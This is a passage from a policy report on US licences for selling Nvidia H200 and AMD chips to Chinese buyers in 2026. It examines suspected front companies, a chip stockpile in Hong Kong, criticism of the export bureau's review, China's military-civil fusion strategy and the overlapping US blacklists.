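| Other approvals | Not broken down | Not broken down | 307,868 | 35.0% |

Seven of the nine approvals in the table are for exactly 75,000 chips. In May, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* had given 75,000 as the maximum per licence. ByteDance and Tencent each reached 150,000 because Nvidia and AMD both received approval to supply them, with the AMD chips going to wholly owned subsidiaries. If BIS meant 75,000 as a limit per customer, it counted each supplier's sales separately.

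A single licence for 75,000 H200s covers about 99 times the computing power at which the November 2026 US rule on remote access starts to apply.

The committee drew attention to four buyers on the Section 1260H list: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Together they received approval for 272,000 chips:

272,000 ÷ 879,868 = 30.9%, or about 31%

However, some of the approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Bloomberg Law and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Their listing shows that another part of the government came to see a military connection, but not that officials ignored an existing designation.

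BIS continued to approve buyers after the summary. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters in July that the latest included a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese companies. By November, BIS had cleared about two dozen Chinese companies to buy or handle H200s, people familiar with the approvals told the New York Times. The total of 879,868 covers only the first few months, so it probably understates what BIS has approved to date.

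### Maginfra and New Matrix

The committee said that every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as "low". This wording suggests that the sellers supplied the ratings, so they may not be BIS's own findings. Because the ratings were all the same, officials could not use them to tell one buyer from another, even though there were serious doubts about some of the parties in the applications.

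Mast suspected that two companies on Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, were fronts for smuggling, and said that "both are fake companies". He said it would be a serious concern if BIS had approved sales to them. A third company, Aivres Systems, also appeared on several Nvidia applications. The committee said public reports had raised questions about the diversion risk from all three.

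Reporters had already visited the registered offices of Maginfra and New Matrix. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a New York Times investigation republished in Turkish, described New Matrix's address on the edge of Beijing as an empty grey shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, which was 17 months old. The Trump administration had allowed New Matrix to build H200s into AI computers, so it was an assembler and may not have been the end user.

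The newspaper also found that two of New Matrix's main owners appeared in Chinese corporate records for companies connected to Wise Road, an investment firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Two analysts believed that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. In September the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at Maginfra's address, and analysts linked Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List.

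An empty registered office does not prove that a company is fake, because the company may work somewhere else. Neither case proves that anyone diverted chips, and the US government has not announced such a finding about either company. But an official or an Nvidia employee could have found the empty offices with a single visit. The links to Wise Road would have been harder to spot, because they ran through individual owners and would not appear in a search of the Entity List for "New Matrix".

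The cases also point to a weakness in the rule's conditions. The rule requires exporters to describe customer screening and physical security at the company that ultimately receives the chips, but not at an assembler that handles them on the way. The assembler must not be on the Entity List or be a military end user, but a new company with no record can easily meet that condition.

### From approval to delivery

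An export licence allows a sale but does not require anyone to complete it. The BIS tables from May list the licences as "Approved, not shipped", and Reuters reported that month that no chips had arrived. Beijing had told Chinese technology companies to wait. Jensen Huang joined President Trump's trip to Beijing, hoping to end the deadlock.

On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who leads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but were "very few". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that he was referring to mainland China and Hong Kong together. His testimony is consistent with Nvidia's accounts, in which H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, according to AiSeek.

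Tom's Hardware reported in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that the two companies received some H200s on the mainland in August, after Beijing relaxed its import restrictions. Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked enough electricity to run them.

About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese officials were still withholding permission for large-scale imports because they did not want China to rely more on American technology.

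BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export licensing since December 2020. If the report is right, most of these chips had already left US control for licensing purposes, even though few had reached mainland data centres. Kessler's description of exports as "trivial" would also have become outdated within four months.

The 600,000 figure may be slightly too high. BIS had approved at least 300,000 AMD chips by 11 May, which leaves no more than 579,868 for Nvidia. A stockpile of 600,000 would therefore require further approvals after that date, which is plausible because BIS was still clearing new buyers in July.

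The stockpile is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. In November, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $2.4 billion from sales of H200s and related chips in China. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would pay for about 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong, in which case Nvidia might not yet have counted them as sales. The anonymous sources could also have overestimated the number.

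Nvidia also said that customers in China and Hong Kong provided about 9.5% of its total revenue. That share must include much more than H200s, because $2.4 billion is 9.5% of only about $25 billion, far less than Nvidia's quarterly revenue.

After the committee published the records, Nvidia said it had "since stopped shipping H200s to China" despite having some licences. It described its earlier shipments as limited, legal and authorised by BIS. The decision does not cancel the licences, so Nvidia could presumably resume sales while they remain valid. EconoTimes points out that the records also do not show whether companies later shipped chips under amended licences or through other places.

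### Was the review lax?

Critics from both parties took the records as evidence that BIS had barely examined its applicants. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bureau "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that companies designated as Chinese military companies had received more than 30% of the chips. He questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review. McGuire spoke of chips "sent" to China, but the 31% is a share of approvals, which would equal the share of deliveries only if every buyer had received the same proportion of its order.

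Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the New York Times that she doubted either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure buyers followed the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

Another criticism is that the January rule relies on the Entity List to exclude companies, so it protects less if BIS stops adding to the list. Meeks said in July that BIS had not added a Chinese company since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that the Commerce Department was holding off on listing the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker ChangXin Memory Technologies and more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks. Two people familiar with the matter said the department wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.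 Kessler answered that enforcing the existing list was important, but enforcing it does not block sales to companies that BIS has decided not to add.

Others saw signs that BIS was being selective. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, noted that BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips and said it did not seem to be approving everything "willy nilly". A BIS spokesperson said that several government agencies consult on each decision and that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year and the licences came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

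The approval share supports the claim of limited volumes better than that of careful selection. Nvidia applied on 19 December 2025 to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s, and by May it had approval to sell 75,000. BIS cut the quantity by five-sixths but still approved Tencent as a buyer. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that officials applied a standard maximum to large customers with different businesses.

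The gap may also have arisen for reasons unrelated to doubts about buyers. Companies may have asked for more than they expected to get. The 50% cap may have ruled out some requests, since exporting all 3,444,160 chips would have required US shipments of about 6.9 million H200s and MI325Xs. Some of the 2.6 million chips without approval may also have been in applications still pending in May.

A BIS spokesman told the New York Times that the bureau had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Stronger enforcement may deter smugglers, but the penalties came before the January rule and are not evidence of how carefully officials reviewed H200 buyers.

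The small number of early deliveries does not show that the review was strict. Patrick Moorhead of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy said that sales were limited because Beijing had not authorised imports. If it had, hundreds of thousands of H200s could have gone to mainland data centres under the same American licences. Some members of Congress have proposed overriding the rule, partly because they do not want to rely on Beijing to keep the chips out.

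### The 2021 licence records

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had published licensing figures once before, in October 2021. They covered suppliers of Huawei, the telecoms company, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. Both companies were on the Entity List, but officials reviewed some sales of less advanced technology to them case by case.

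| | Huawei's suppliers | SMIC's suppliers | Nvidia and AMD sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2020 to April 2021 | November 2020 to April 2021 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approved | 113 licences worth $61 billion | 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion | 879,868 chips |
| Approval share | 69% of applications | More than 90% of applications | 26% of chips requested |

The 2021 approval rates measure the share of applications approved, while the 2026 figure measures the share of chips, which helps explain why the 2021 rates look much higher. If BIS approves an application for 445,000 chips but allows only 75,000, the approval rate is 100% counting applications and 17% counting chips. The 2021 licences also covered many kinds of goods and technology, whereas the 2026 licences covered two of the most powerful AI chips that American companies had ever received permission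 to sell to China.

At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips approved by May 2026 would be worth about $26 billion, roughly a quarter of the $103 billion in licences for Huawei's and SMIC's suppliers in 2021. Those suppliers won approval for most of their applications even though their customers were on the Entity List, so an exporter could not have predicted the results from the list alone.

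## What military-civil fusion is and how far it has gone

The argument over the H200 licences is partly about how close companies such as Tencent and Baidu are to China's armed forces. American officials have often described military-civil fusion as a finished system that lets the military take whatever it wants from any company, while Chinese defence experts more often describe it as a reform that keeps running into obstacles.

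### From civil-military integration to fusion

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping began a policy of "civil-military integration" (*junmin jiehe*), which encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. His priority was to rebuild the civilian economy after Mao, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*. Private companies gained little defence work from the policy. They struggled through the 1990s and 2000s to raise the money or build the skills to enter the defence market, according to Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Center for a New American Security, 2021). The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, kept buying from the same state conglomerates, in some cases apparently because of corruption.

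The current name dates from 2007, when Hu Jintao called for "Military-Civil Fusion with Chinese characteristics" (Tobin, Goldman and Kurata, *Beyond Fusion*, 2024). Xi Jinping, who took power in 2012, made fusion (*junmin ronghe*) a national strategy and put much more weight on bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. In 2017 he set up the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission to oversee it. That October the Communist Party added fusion to the strategies listed in its constitution.

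Chinese leaders have since used the term less often in public, and outside researchers have not established why. In 2023 Xi promoted a broader phrase, "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities". *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) describes this as a bigger undertaking than fusion. It is meant to pool strategic resources across civilian and military bodies, central and provincial governments, and state and private companies. Very little public information exists on how it works. Xi's report to the 2017 party congress had already used similar wording, calling for "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities".

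The change in vocabulary is therefore poor evidence that Beijing has dropped the policy. According to Cheung, the fusion commission still oversees dual-use matters, and the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 to handle mainly civilian research. Tang explains in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* that China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, released in March 2026, also has a section on fusion.

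### What money encourages

Most of the policy's tools are incentives. Since 2015 the PLA has been building public platforms where companies can find and bid for its contracts. The 2026 plan promises better "green channels" to speed advanced civilian technology into military use. In Shenzhen, a military "rapid-response small group" looks for commercial products that the armed forces could adopt, much as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit does.

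A small contract can be worth more to a company than its price because it can lead to further work that the PLA offers only by invitation, often at better margins than civilian sales. Registered military suppliers can also receive subsidies.

The state also invests in companies directly. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 fusion funds created since 2015, with expected funding of over $68.5 billion over several years. This figure probably overstates what companies received. Some funds seem not to have spent all they raised, others may have claimed more than they had, and some of the money may have gone back to state-owned arms makers.

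Universities contribute research and trained people. The best known are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven public universities with long-standing military ties. But several hundred Chinese universities receive military funding, teach military students, do defence research or have set up laboratories for it. The state's defence industry regulator also supports civilian universities through "joint construction" programmes. The State Department has also cited the China Scholarship Council, which requires students it funds abroad to report on their research to Chinese diplomats.

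Some laboratories bring civilian companies and arms makers together. Baidu, an approved buyer of Nvidia chips, set up a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics. Their work reportedly included using AI for military command and control.

### What the law compels

In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, said that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". Kania and Laskai found no statute that creates such a duty. The 2017 constitutional amendment that the investor Peter Thiel had cited as evidence changed the Chinese Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members. The amended text includes fusion in a list with rural revitalisation and sustainable development, and contains no requirements for companies.

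China's legislature put a law to promote fusion on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by autumn 2018, but made limited progress over the next two years. Chinese experts complained that the lack of a clear legal basis was holding the policy back, particularly on questions such as who owns the intellectual property when a company and a military institute work together.

Other Chinese laws impose vague duties that officials could stretch to cover technology. The National Defence Law of 1997 provides for legal action against anyone who refuses to perform "national defense obligations". The National Security Law of 2015 requires citizens and companies to safeguard national security, which the party defines to include economic and technological security. Neither law explicitly requires a company to hand its products or designs to the PLA.

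However, the lack of a specific law gives a foreign supplier little protection. Kania and Laskai accept that Chinese officials who want a technology badly enough can force a company to give it up without any legal basis. But they argue that officials cannot run a whole defence industry this way. A modern weapon may contain tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and those suppliers have to solve problems together over many years.

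Companies can also resist government requests. When China's internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company DiDi for user data, DiDi eventually supplied it on paper, which made it harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring programme. These disputes concerned commercially valuable data and took place before 2021, so they are weak evidence of how the same companies would respond to a military request today.

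### Ford's claim and China's reply

Christopher Ford, then the US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, made the best-known case for assuming that sensitive technology sold to Chinese civilian users will reach the military. Ford (2018) explained in *Chinese Technology Transfer Challenges to U.S. Export Control Policy* that export controls depend on barriers that keep a sensitive item with its approved user, including laws, company procedures and promises about end use. The United States can help a government that cannot maintain these barriers, but it can do much less if the government has decided to remove them, which Ford believed was the purpose of fusion.

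He concluded that "very little credence can be given to China's commitments". If a technology was in any way accessible to China and Chinese officials thought it useful to the military, they would make it available to the military "pretty much no matter what". A buyer's promise on an export licence could not override a strategy that Xi personally oversaw.

Ford drew this conclusion mainly from China's declared aims. In a later speech, published on his website New Paradigms Forum, he based it on the strategy's "explicit premises". By 2020 he described the "now-routine diversion" of advanced technology from civilian organisations to the PLA, in New Paradigms Forum's *Preventing U.S. Industry's Exploitation by China's "Military-Civil Fusion" Strategy*. But a government that announces it will remove every barrier between two sectors may fail to do so.

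The main case in Ford's 2018 speech is the 2016 US indictment of China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company, for conspiring to obtain American nuclear expertise without authorisation. An American citizen charged alongside the company later pleaded guilty. The case supports Ford's view that a Chinese company may ignore US licensing rules even for technology it might have obtained legally, but his account of it does not include a transfer from a civilian company to the Chinese military.

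Ford proposed relying less on promises and internal firewalls when deciding what to sell. He did not call for an end to all technology trade. He said that many technologies had no special military significance, and that American nuclear companies had good reasons to want Chinese customers.

Eight days after the speech, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying rejected the charge that China illicitly obtained American technology for military purposes, calling it "entirely groundless and irresponsible" (Majumdar, 2018). The Chinese government does not deny that fusion exists, and regularly publishes plans for it.

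Beijing describes fusion as a way for economic development and military modernisation to support each other. Xi told the 2017 party congress that making the country prosperous and its military strong should "go hand in hand". Official policy describes civilian technology entering military use and military technology being sold in civilian markets.

Chinese officials accuse Washington of hypocrisy for condemning a practice it pioneered. Chinese scholars use the term military-civil fusion for the American system too, and many consider the United States the most "fused" country. The PLA has copied the prize competitions of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The comparison is partly fair, since the Pentagon relies heavily on private companies and universities. But an American company can openly refuse military work, as Google did when it withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI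 programme. Chinese companies that refuse have much weaker legal protection.

### The sceptics' case

Kania and Laskai argue that American officials wrongly treated fusion as something China had already achieved, when it was still an ambition. They saw Xi's personal attention to fusion as a sign that earlier reforms had stalled. State conglomerates still protected their monopolies, while private companies faced slow licensing and secrecy requirements and had better opportunities in civilian markets.

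Chinese experts estimated that only 2% of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, mostly in supporting roles, up from less than 1% in 2010. About 1,000 private companies held the main certificate for developing or producing advanced weapons in 2016, though much military work does not require it. Companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong, could not get the licences needed to take part fully. That rule would have kept many of China's largest internet companies out of the most sensitive projects, unless officials made an exception.

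Kania and Laskai acknowledge the danger to technology exporters. CNAS's *A Sharper Approach to China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy Begins by Dispelling Myths* (2021), which summarises their argument, says that Chinese companies have "on several occasions" acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. Kania and Laskai disagree with Ford about how often this happens and whether officials should treat every Chinese company as a likely channel. Ford's claim would be very hard to disprove because much of the relevant evidence is secret, but the sceptics' estimates can be checked against later data on who supplies the PLA.

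### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

The largest public study of these suppliers comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, then checked a sample by hand. They defined AI-related work broadly, including drones, data processing, simulators and logistics systems as well as AI models.

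A total of 3,789 organisations appeared in the notices as bidders, and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations where they could. They sorted these repeat winners into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report any state ownership:

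| | State-owned companies | Research institutions | Nontraditional vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat winners | 40 | 55 | 243 |
| Contracts won | About 410 | 423 | 764 |
| Total disclosed value | $242.9 million | $43.4 million | $100.8 million |
| Average disclosed value | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |
| Share of recorded bids that won | 63% | 61% | 61% |

The number of state-owned companies is 338 minus the number in the other two groups. The estimate of 410 contracts comes from dividing their total value by their average value, then adjusting for the 21% of contracts with no published price.

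Nontraditional vendors make up 72% of the repeat winners and won nearly half of this group's contracts. State-owned companies won only about a quarter of the contracts, but they received most of the money:

242.9 ÷ (242.9 + 43.4 + 100.8) = 62.7%, or about 63%

That averages roughly $6.1 million per state-owned company and $415,000 per nontraditional vendor. CETC won 90 contracts. Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with established defence ties.

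McFaul and colleagues say the similar success rates challenge the idea that state companies face few rivals, but the rates are limited evidence of fair competition. The notices name only the three most competitive bidders, so many failed bids are missing. Of all the bidders in the notices, 59% won nothing, and the comparison leaves them out because it covers only organisations that won at least twice. It therefore excludes every company that tried to enter the market and failed.

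Some "nontraditional" vendors have ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, is classed as nontraditional, but its founder had been a senior engineer at a state-owned aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in it. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force its TB-001 combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system. Beijing could reasonably call the sale a success for fusion, but it is not an example of the military finding a start-up without state connections.

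Another example is iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, the most of any nontraditional vendor. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives then became its ultimate owners. BIS had put iFlytek on the Entity List in 2019.

The study found less familiar suppliers among universities. An Australian research institute's tracker of military ties rated 29 of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts as "high" or "very high" risk, and 14 as "medium" or "low". The other eight were not in the tracker. East China Normal University, rated "low", won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles perceive their surroundings.

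These figures cover a small part of the market. The 2,090 notices with prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending runs to several hundred billion dollars a year. The data lack classified contracts and some notices from early 2023. The researchers say they cannot tell whether fusion policy caused the newer companies to take part. Many were founded during a boom in China's technology industry and might have looked for military customers anyway.

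In a later opinion article, two of the researchers were less cautious and described China as "rapidly integrating" civilian innovation into its military capabilities, according to CSET's *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025). The contract data support the claim that civilian companies are taking part, but they do not measure how quickly the PLA puts those companies' products to use or how well the products work.

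### What the PLA asks for

A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), looked at what the PLA wanted to buy. The researchers collected more than 9,000 unclassified requests for proposals from the same two years and used a language model to translate them. They read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting.

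The requests included tools to predict political unrest from news and social media, detect ships and submarines, and generate deepfakes. One sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Most projects had small budgets, and deadlines were often only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes.

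Probasco and colleagues believe the PLA published such specific requests to attract commercial companies that had not worked with it before. This is plausible, because China's state arms makers have struggled to develop some of the necessary AI technology. It would also fit the large number of small companies among the contract winners.

A request shows only that some part of the PLA wanted a product. It may have gone unanswered, or the resulting prototype may have failed. The researchers did not count the requests by type, because many covered several technologies or gave too little detail. They also withheld references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so others cannot easily check the quotations.

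### Wide participation and poor integration

In an April 2025 paper, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared China with the United States on four channels through which civilian and military sectors can integrate, and found China well behind. This seems at first to conflict with the fact that hundreds of civilian companies have been winning PLA contracts.

Both findings can be true partly because China has so many technology companies. If it had 200,000 private high-tech companies and 2% of them did defence work, that would be 4,000 companies, more than all the bidders in the CSET contract data. The PLA would have many suppliers to choose from, even though 98% of private high-tech companies did no defence work. The 2% estimate is from 2019, and the share may have grown since.

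A contract also does not guarantee useful results. A company may build a good prototype and never get a larger order. Its software may not work with a state conglomerate's equipment, or the PLA unit that paid for it may have no way to share it. Each case would add to the count of civilian suppliers while doing little for China's military strength. The same problems occur in the United States, so Ding's comparison with another country is more informative than a count of Chinese contracts alone.

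Chinese official sources also suggest slow progress. In 2019 the PLA's newspaper warned that fusion was slow or even stalling in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still trying to simplify the process for certifying suppliers. The 2026 plan repeats old goals, which Tang takes as a sign that earlier reforms fell short. That inference is reasonable, though governments also repeat policies that are working. Tang also notes that recent five-year goals have come with more specific regulations, and that China's military improved substantially over the past decade despite these inefficiencies.

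In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Kania (2023) told a US congressional commission that fusion was unlikely to achieve the "truly seamless integration" the party wanted, but still called it a "critical enabler".

The kind of transfer that worried Ford can happen even when integration is inefficient, so inefficiency offers limited reassurance to officials deciding on a chip licence. A smoothly integrated defence industry needs thousands of companies to cooperate, but a single company can give a military laboratory access to its computers. The PLA also does not always need a company's cooperation. Probasco and colleagues found evidence that it was using Chinese language models trained on American chips and seeking American-designed chips for itself. If a developer publishes such a model for anyone to download, the PLA can use it without signing a contract or telling the developer.

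## Why fusion makes a buyer's end use hard to assess

Officials who review licences case by case must decide whether a Chinese buyer and its plans are civilian or military. The main legal test comes from the military end-user rule, which BIS first applied to China in 2007 and widened in 2020. An official can apply the test correctly and still approve a sale that helps the PLA, because the buyer's customers, partners and products may all come to serve the military in ways that do not appear in the application.

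### The military end-user rule

The 2007 version of the rule required a licence for certain exports to China if the exporter knew they were for a military end use. It did not cover civilian sales to Chinese companies that also did military work. According to a law firm's analysis on JD Supra, the Bush administration deliberately left those companies out because it was hard to tell which ones counted as supporting military uses.

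The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020), which took effect on 29 June, introduced a licence requirement for sales of listed items to military end users in China, even if the items are for purely civilian work. A military end user can be an army, a national police force, an intelligence agency, or any person or organisation "whose actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses. If a shipyard that builds warships counts as a military end user, for example, an exporter needs a licence to sell it listed electronics for its payroll office.

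The 2020 rule also widened the definition of "military end use". The older definition covered items for the "use" of military equipment, which meant operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing together. Since 2020, an item has only had to support or contribute to any one of these activities. An instrument that helps a workshop repair fighter engines is now covered, even if it has no part in installing or operating them.

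BIS added 17 classifications to the list of covered items, covering many commercial semiconductors and consumer electronics, and adopted a presumption of denial. It had been receiving only two or three applications a year for military uses or users in China, Russia and Venezuela combined, which it attributed to the likelihood of refusal. Officials therefore had few past cases to guide them when the definition of military use expanded.

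The new definition does not specify how much military work makes a company a military end user. Covington's *BIS Tightens Export Controls* (2020), another law firm's guide, warned that many Chinese companies might qualify, depending on how officials interpreted "support". The JD Supra analysis asked whether a company would count if its dealings with the military were unrelated to the American product. BIS told exporters to carry out "increased diligence" in view of China's "widespread civil-military integration", in effect leaving them to answer a question that officials had considered too difficult in 2007.

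*Unpacking Expanding Export Controls and Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2020 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicted that the uncertainty would fade as exporters learned which buyers BIS approved. It also warned that some sellers would wrongly conclude that a customer was military and give up a harmless sale.

Exporters already need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to almost any buyer in China, so for these chips the definitions of military users and uses matter later, when officials review licence applications. The January 2026 rule excludes military users and uses from case-by-case review, and officials have to decide which buyers the exclusion covers.

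### The end of the exception for civilian buyers

Until June 2020, exporters could send certain items controlled for national security to civilian users in China for civilian use without a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020) ended this exception for China and other countries of national security concern.

BIS said that civilian and military technology development in these countries was becoming more integrated, which made it harder for companies to know who would use their products. It cited three kinds of evidence:

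- export data on buyers that had used the exception
- published government strategies for civil-military integration
- enforcement cases in which "purported civil end users" had diverted American items to the military

The enforcement cases are the most direct evidence, but BIS did not name them or say how many there were. It also acknowledged that many countries align civilian and defence technology for ordinary economic reasons.

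Ending the exception let officials examine each sale before shipment. They can use intelligence that a company does not have, but they also have difficulty assessing a buyer whose military work is secret or has not yet begun. According to the JD Supra analysis, it was unclear what an applicant could submit to overcome a general concern about fusion.

### Three lists with different standards

The government also names particular companies. BIS has kept a Military End-User List since December 2020, alongside the Entity List, and the Defense Department publishes the Section 1260H list.

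| | Entity List | Military End-User List | Section 1260H list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury | The same committee | The Defense Department |
| Standard | Involvement, or a significant risk of involvement, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy | Meets the definition of a military end user | Military ownership or control, or a contribution to China's defence industry through fusion |
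| General effect on exports | A licence for most or all items subject to the EAR, often with a presumption of denial | A licence for items covered by the military end-user rule, with a presumption of denial | None by itself |
| Effect on case-by-case review of AI chips | Excludes the company | Excludes the company | Does not exclude the company |

The Military End-User List is not complete, so an exporter still has to investigate a company that is not on it. The Section 1260H standard is broader in one respect, because a company can meet it through its place in China's fusion system, without any finding about how it would use a particular American product. This helps explain how the Pentagon and BIS could treat the same chip buyer differently.

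On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon named Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in an updated list of Chinese military companies (The Straits Times, *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military*, 2026). The list covered 188 entities (Jamison, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*, 2026). The Pentagon had published a similar version in February and withdrawn it without explanation. The February version dropped the memory chipmakers ChangXin Memory Technologies and Yangtze Memory Technologies, and the June list restored them (Space War, *Pentagon says Alibaba, Baidu and other tech firms aiding China's military*). An exporter that relied on the February version would have had to reverse its view of both chipmakers within four months.

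A Section 1260H listing restricts Pentagon contracts with a company and, from 2027, Pentagon purchases of its products through third parties. Several companies have gone to court over the list (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). In August an appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that unclassified records did not support the claim that it contributed to China's defence industry, and told a lower court to reconsider. The same month, the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec won a preliminary injunction blocking its listing.

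Alibaba won a narrower victory in October, when the judge stopped the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they worked with Alibaba's lobbyists. Alibaba remains on the list while it challenges the designation. These cases suggest that the public evidence available to an exporter can be too limited to show whether a company has military ties. They do not establish that the companies lack such ties, and the government may have classified evidence.

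### The suspended affiliates rule

The lists are also easier to avoid if a listed company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS published a rule that would extend the restrictions on certain listed parties to companies in which they own at least 50%. The rule would add their stakes together, so it would cover a company owned 30% by one listed party and 25% by another.

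The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. While the rule is suspended, a parent company's listing does not automatically cover its subsidiaries, although exporters should treat a listed parent as a warning sign.

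The 50% rule would probably miss some companies with close ties to a listed one, because it counts only shares that listed parties own, not shares owned by unlisted people close to them. iFlytek Digital, for example, belongs to executives of the listed company iFlytek rather than to iFlytek itself, and New Matrix's reported links to Wise Road also ran through individuals.

### Companies with civilian and military customers

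A buyer may serve both civilian and military markets even when its identity and owners are clear. Baidu, for example, could truthfully say that it wanted H200 chips for its search engine, but an official would still have to judge how Baidu's joint laboratory with CETC, a military electronics maker, should affect the licence decision.

Even if a buyer uses new chips only for civilian work, the sale may help the military. Suppose an internet company runs its search engine on 20,000 older chips. It buys 20,000 H200s under licence, moves the search engine to them and uses the older chips for a military contract. The H200s never do any military work, but buying them has freed the older chips for the PLA. To prevent this, officials would have to refuse the licence or control what the company did with all its computers.

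Alibaba is a more disputed example. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo accusing the company of providing technical support for Chinese military "operations" against American targets. AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025) says the memo also accused Alibaba of giving the Chinese authorities and the PLA customer data such as IP addresses and payment records. Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025) adds that the alleged help included AI-related services.

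Alibaba called the White House memo's claims of military ties "completely false" and the memo a "malicious PR operation". China's embassy in Washington also denied the claims. The Financial Times could not verify them, and the memo did not identify the alleged targets, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025). After the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of military-related firms in June 2026, the company told Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, that it was not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy" (*Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms*, 2026).

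The memo is weak public evidence for its claims about Alibaba. But by May 2026 BIS had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips for Alibaba, which another part of the government had reportedly accused of helping the PLA. If the accusation were true, Alibaba could provide that help from its own data centres. The chips would stay with the approved buyer, and an inspector checking their location would find nothing wrong.

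### Cloud providers and changing tenants

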